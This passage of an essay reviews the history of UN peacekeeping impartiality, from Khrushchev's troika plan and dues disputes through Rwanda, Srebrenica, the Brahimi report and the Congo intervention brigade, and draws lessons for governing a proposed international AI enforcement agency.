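In September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, communist and neutral countries. He explained the plan to the General Assembly on 3 October (United Nations, *882nd Plenary Meeting*, 1960). He argued that nobody could fairly represent three groups of states with such different interests. He admitted that the West would never trust a communist Secretary-General and asked why he should trust a Western one.

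He was also thinking about the international force that governments were then discussing as part of complete disarmament. If the Secretary-General commanded it, the fate of millions would depend on one man's conscience. He privately told Nasser that he would rather live with the threat of American missiles than with an international force under American command.

Time's *Russia The Three Horses* pointed out that the three leaders would have had to agree on everything, so the Soviet member could have vetoed any order. Khrushchev responded to the charge of paralysis by saying that the three would have a duty to find decisions acceptable to all. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, was not persuaded and told the Assembly that a divided executive could not act quickly enough.

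Hammarskjöld answered Khrushchev's demand for his resignation that afternoon. According to the United Nations' *883rd Plenary Meeting* (1960), he said he would have to stay because Moscow would accept only the three-person plan in his place. He argued that the great powers did not need the UN to protect them, but that all other countries did and a weak executive would be useless to those countries.

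The plan failed mainly because the neutral countries did not want it. It would have given them a veto of their own, but most of them preferred an executive that could act. A change to the UN Charter would also have needed American ratification. Even Nasser, who shared many of Khrushchev's complaints, told him that the Secretary-General's conduct depended on the powers he was given and on the people who carried out his orders.

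Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, on his way to talks with Katanga's leader. The Soviet Union then gave up the three-person plan and proposed a single temporary head, according to Papers Past's *Soviet ‘Troika’ Plan Dropped*. That November the Assembly appointed U Thant, a diplomat from neutral Burma.

The Soviet Union had not lost much, because it could still veto the Security Council's nomination of any Secretary-General it distrusted. It could not veto what he did afterwards, and Thant oversaw the final campaign against Katanga. A veto over the appointment gives a great power some protection without stopping the daily work, provided that someone can act while the post is empty. MIRI's November 2025 draft is closer to Khrushchev's plan, because it gives the United States and China vetoes over the technical staff.

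### Refusing to pay

The Soviet Union also refused to pay for the forces in Egypt and the Congo, and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo. They argued that the General Assembly had no right to charge members for such operations. In July 1962 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to five, that the costs were ordinary UN expenses, which the Assembly could divide among all members.

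Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that owes two full years of dues loses its vote in the General Assembly. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed that much, and the United States threatened to enforce the rule. The Assembly avoided a confrontation by going almost a whole session without formal votes. In August 1965 the United States dropped its threat and announced that it, too, might refuse to pay for operations it opposed.

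The United States later used its dues as leverage more successfully than the Soviet Union had. In 1985 Congress voted to cut payments unless the largest contributors got more say over the budget. The next year the Assembly agreed to seek consensus on budgets, which gave large contributors something close to a veto. In 1999 Congress offered to pay $926 million in arrears in return for reforms and lower dues, and the Assembly cut the American share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%.

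In 1994, Congress also capped American payments for peacekeeping at 25% of the total. The UN currently charges the United States 26.15%, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) gives a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, so the difference is only about $59 million a year. Most of the recent increase in American debt must therefore come from bills that the United States has not paid at all.

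In August 2025 President Trump cancelled about $800 million that Congress had approved for peacekeeping. His budget office proposed paying nothing in 2026 and cited failures in Mali, Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. That autumn the UN decided to send home 13,000 to 14,000 peacekeepers, about a quarter of the total, from 11 missions, according to TRT World's *UN to cut quarter of peacekeepers worldwide amid funding shortfall*. In early 2026 Pakistan, which supplies many of the troops, said that missions were patrolling less and had become less mobile, according to Dawn's *UN liquidity crisis undermining peacekeeping operations, warns Pakistan*.

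The United States has made some payments since, but at the end of September 2026 it still owed $4.26 billion for peacekeeping and the regular budget. Its dues for both total about $2.1 billion a year at current rates, so the debt equals about two years of dues. Article 19 doesn't count the latest bills, which may give Washington more time before it loses its vote. Venezuela, which owed only $38 million, had already lost its vote by January, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*. Article 19 would not affect the American veto in the Security Council.

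Withholding money is a clumsy way to influence a force, because it weakens missions the payer likes as well as those it dislikes, but it is still a serious danger for an AI agency. The United States and China together must pay about half the UN's peacekeeping budget, and under MIRI's November draft they would pay the technical body's entire regular budget.

A reserve would make it harder for a state to cripple such an agency by withholding money. If a state that paid 26% of the budget stopped contributing, a reserve equal to one year's spending would cover the gap for almost four years. If the state paid half, the reserve would last two years. The UN had no cash reserves at the start of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*. Its rules also require it to credit members for unspent money, even money that some of them never paid in. Secretary-General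 António Guterres called this problem "Kafkaesque" in a letter quoted in Fox News' *UN faces severe cash crisis as Trump admin ramps up pressure*.

### Rwanda and Srebrenica

Following Hammarskjöld's rules did the most harm during mass murder. In January 1994 an informant told Roméo Dallaire, the commander of a small UN force in Rwanda, that Hutu extremists were hiding weapons and preparing to kill members of the Tutsi minority. Dallaire planned to seize the weapons, but UN headquarters forbade the raid because it went beyond his mandate. Headquarters told him to inform Rwanda's president, whose party's militia was involved.

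The genocide began in April. After extremists murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its troops and the Security Council cut the force from about 2,500 to 270. The genocide killed around 800,000 people in 100 days. Rwanda's government held an elected seat on the Council at the time, so it could follow the discussions and see how little other members were willing to do.

In Bosnia, the Council declared the besieged Muslim town of Srebrenica a "safe area" in 1993. UN planners wanted about 34,000 extra troops to deter attacks on it and five other safe areas, but the Council chose an option with 7,600. Air strikes needed the approval of both the UN and NATO, so either could block them. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces pushed past a few hundred Dutch peacekeepers and murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

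Even-handedness was one cause of these failures among several. Both forces were much too weak, and few governments wanted to risk more soldiers. The United States had recently lost 18 in a battle in Somalia, and the Bosnian Serbs had taken hundreds of peacekeepers hostage weeks before they attacked Srebrenica. But treating murderers and their victims as two parties to a peace process gave officials a respectable reason for doing nothing. Secretary-General Kofi Annan, who had run the UN's peacekeeping department when it stopped Dallaire's raid, criticised the organisation's "institutional ideology of impartiality" in his 1999 report on Srebrenica.

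### How the Brahimi report redefined impartiality

Annan asked a panel under Lakhdar Brahimi, a former Algerian foreign minister, to work out what should change. Its *Report of the Panel on United Nations Peace Operations* (2000) blamed much of the damage to peacekeeping's reputation on a "reluctance to distinguish victim from aggressor". The panel redefined impartiality as loyalty to the UN Charter and to the aims of the mission's mandate, and said that treating every party equally regardless of its conduct could amount to appeasement.

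The panel said that peacekeepers who saw violence against civilians should presume they were allowed to stop it if they could. It also wanted the Council to leave a new mandate in draft until governments had promised enough troops, so that the Council would not again promise protection without the troops to provide it, as it had in Srebrenica. A 2008 UN handbook compared a good peacekeeper to a referee, who favours neither team but penalises fouls.

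A referee needs clear rules, however, and a mandate to protect civilians leaves a commander to decide which threats matter most. If the mandate is unfair, a force that follows it will be unfair too. A training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would be a much better rule for a referee, since it is the same for everyone and leaves little room for interpretation. MIRI's restrictions on research would leave more room, because someone would have to decide which methods are dangerous.

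### The Force Intervention Brigade

The Security Council took the new approach much further in March 2013, when it voted unanimously to add a Force Intervention Brigade to its mission in the eastern Congo. South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi supplied about 3,000 soldiers, who could attack armed groups first, alone or with the Congolese army. Several governments were uneasy about this, and the Council stated in the resolution that the brigade was an exception and set no precedent.

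The brigade's first opponent was the M23, a rebel movement led mainly by Tutsis. UN investigators said Rwanda was arming it, which Rwanda denied. The Congolese army and the brigade defeated the rebels by November 2013. Western governments had also cut aid to Rwanda, which probably helped.

The brigade was much less active against the FDLR, a Hutu group whose founders included perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide. There were practical reasons for this. FDLR fighters lived among civilians, and Congolese officers had often cooperated with them. In early 2015 the UN withdrew its support for a planned offensive because the Congolese government had put it under two generals whom the UN suspected of serious abuses. But Tanzania was also on bad terms with Rwanda and had publicly urged it to negotiate with the FDLR, so Rwanda had grounds to suspect that the brigade was choosing its targets for political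 reasons.

All three contributors belong to the same southern African bloc as the Congo, so the brigade broke Hammarskjöld's rule against interested states. That interest is probably why they were willing to fight. Countries with nothing at stake are more credible as impartial peacekeepers, but they are seldom willing to risk their soldiers' lives in someone else's war. An AI enforcement force would face the same difficulty in a raid that met resistance.

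The victory did not last either. The M23 took up arms again in late 2021, and the UN mission could not stop the group and Rwandan troops from capturing the city of Goma in January 2025.

### Paddon Rhoads's criticism

The political scientist Emily Paddon Rhoads studied the Congo mission for *Taking Sides in Peacekeeping* (2016). She calls the approach that followed the Brahimi report "assertive impartiality", because peacekeepers must judge the parties' conduct and act on that judgment. She argues that governments disagree about how to make these judgments, and that the mission lost credibility when it claimed to act for all civilians while working with a Congolese army that abused many of them. Commanders also promised protection, but the governments that contributed troops would not risk their soldiers to provide it.

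Defenders of the new approach reply that staying passive also favors one side, usually the better-armed one. In 2015 a UN panel led by José Ramos-Horta, a former president of East Timor, took a middle position. It insisted that impartiality was no excuse for failing to protect civilians, but urged extreme caution about giving peacekeepers combat tasks.

Paddon Rhoads's evidence counts more against the way the UN applied impartiality than against the principle itself. The UN's refusal to work with the two generals in 2015 was a good example of impartiality, because it applied its human rights rules to its own host even though this meant giving up an offensive it wanted. But outsiders saw the brigade attack one group and not the other, and had no easy way to check the reasons. An AI agency could reduce suspicion of bias by publishing every suspected breach and the action it took, or its reasons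 for taking none.

### What the statistics add

Peacekeepers seem to save lives. In *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (2013), Hultman, Kathman and Shannon compared monthly troop numbers with killings of civilians in African civil wars from 1991 to 2008. Their model predicts about 106 deaths a month with no UN troops and fewer than two with 8,000. The estimate is uncertain because governments choose where to send peacekeepers and few missions in the sample were that large.

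Vincenzo Bove and Andrea Ruggeri asked whether the mix of nationalities matters in *Kinds of Blue* (2016), which also covers missions from 1991 to 2008. One way they measured diversity was by the chance that two randomly chosen peacekeepers come from different countries. If *s* is each country's share of the force, that chance is:

D = 1 − (the sum of *s*² over all countries)

A peacekeeping force's diversity can be measured as the chance that two randomly chosen members come from different countries. A force with ten equal national contingents scores 0.90, while one in which a single country supplies 70% of the personnel and three others supply 10% each scores 0.48. Bove and Ruggeri found less violence against civilians where missions were more diverse. This may be because mixed forces combine more skills and seem less like the tool of one country. But missions with broad political support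 may also attract more contributors and work better for reasons unrelated to their diversity.

Like Clark and Sohn's national quotas, the index also ignores alliances. Twenty NATO members with 5% each would score 0.95.

Two other studies found drawbacks to Hammarskjöld's restrictions on who may serve. *Peacekeeping Effectiveness and Blue Helmets' Distance from Locals* (Bove and Ruggeri, 2019) reported that violence was higher where peacekeepers came from geographically and culturally distant countries, perhaps because they understood less of what local people told them. Peacekeepers from neighbouring countries understand more, but they are also more likely to have a stake in the war. *Better Peacekeepers, Better Protection?* (Haass and Ansorg, 2018) linked troops from better-funded armies to fewer civilian deaths, and excluding the permanent five rules out some of the best-funded armies.

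In *United Nations Bias and Force Commitments in Civil Conflicts* (2014), Michelle Benson and Jacob Kathman used Security Council resolutions to identify which side the Council favoured in African civil wars, then compared this with the fighting and the number of troops the Council committed. The Council tended to commit more troops when its preferred side was doing badly, which suggests that it uses peacekeepers partly to influence who wins. This does not prove that the Council is unfair. It may favour one side for a good reason, such as the other side massacring civilians, and the statistics cannot easily distinguish bias from a fair judgment against one side.

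Fjelde, Hultman and Nilsson found a clearer imbalance in *Protection Through Presence* (2019), a study of where peacekeepers were stationed in African conflicts. Rebels committed less violence against civilians in areas with peacekeepers, but the peacekeepers did much less to restrain government forces. This is probably because a mission needs the host government's consent and may have to leave if it confronts the army. Requiring consent is meant to keep the UN neutral, but it can make the UN lenient towards governments.

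A force may be more effective if it seems unbiased. William Nomikos's *Peacekeeping and the Enforcement of Intergroup Cooperation* (2022) reports an experiment in which people in Mali played a game where they could cooperate with someone from another ethnic group. They cooperated more when they learned that UN peacekeepers would punish cheating, but French soldiers, from the former colonial power, did not have the same effect. A game with small sums of money differs greatly from a war, and people in Beijing or Washington may judge the UN differently from people in Bamako.

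### Which safeguards lasted

| Hammarskjöld's rule | Suez force | Congo, 1960–64 | Intervention Brigade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host consents | Yes, until 1967 | Yes, but rivals claimed to be the host | Yes |
| Force only in self-defence | Yes | Not after early 1961 | No |
| No troops from the permanent five | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No troops from interested states | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| No part in internal conflicts | Yes | Not after early 1961 | No |

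Keeping out great-power troops worked fairly well in all three forces, though it did not stop the United States from influencing the Congo operation through American officials, aircraft and money. The UN has relaxed the rule elsewhere. In 2015, China sent an infantry battalion to South Sudan, where its state oil company had large investments and the UN mandate included protecting civilians at oil installations. An AI force that excluded American and Chinese soldiers would need similar limits on who supplied its senior staff and transport.

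A single leader whom both blocs had accepted also proved better than a divided leadership. Thant could order a campaign in Katanga that several great powers disliked. A committee with three vetoes would probably have blocked it. Mixed national contingents made it harder for one state to misuse a force, but also made the force less reliable in a fight.

The consent rule was the most durable, and it is the main reason peacekeepers have never coerced a great power. In November 1956, while the General Assembly was organising the Suez force, Soviet tanks were crushing an uprising in Hungary. The Assembly told the Soviet Union to withdraw, but Moscow ignored it and the Hungarian government that Moscow had installed refused to admit even UN observers, so no peacekeepers went. Britain and France, by contrast, accepted a force in Egypt because they had already decided to stop fighting.
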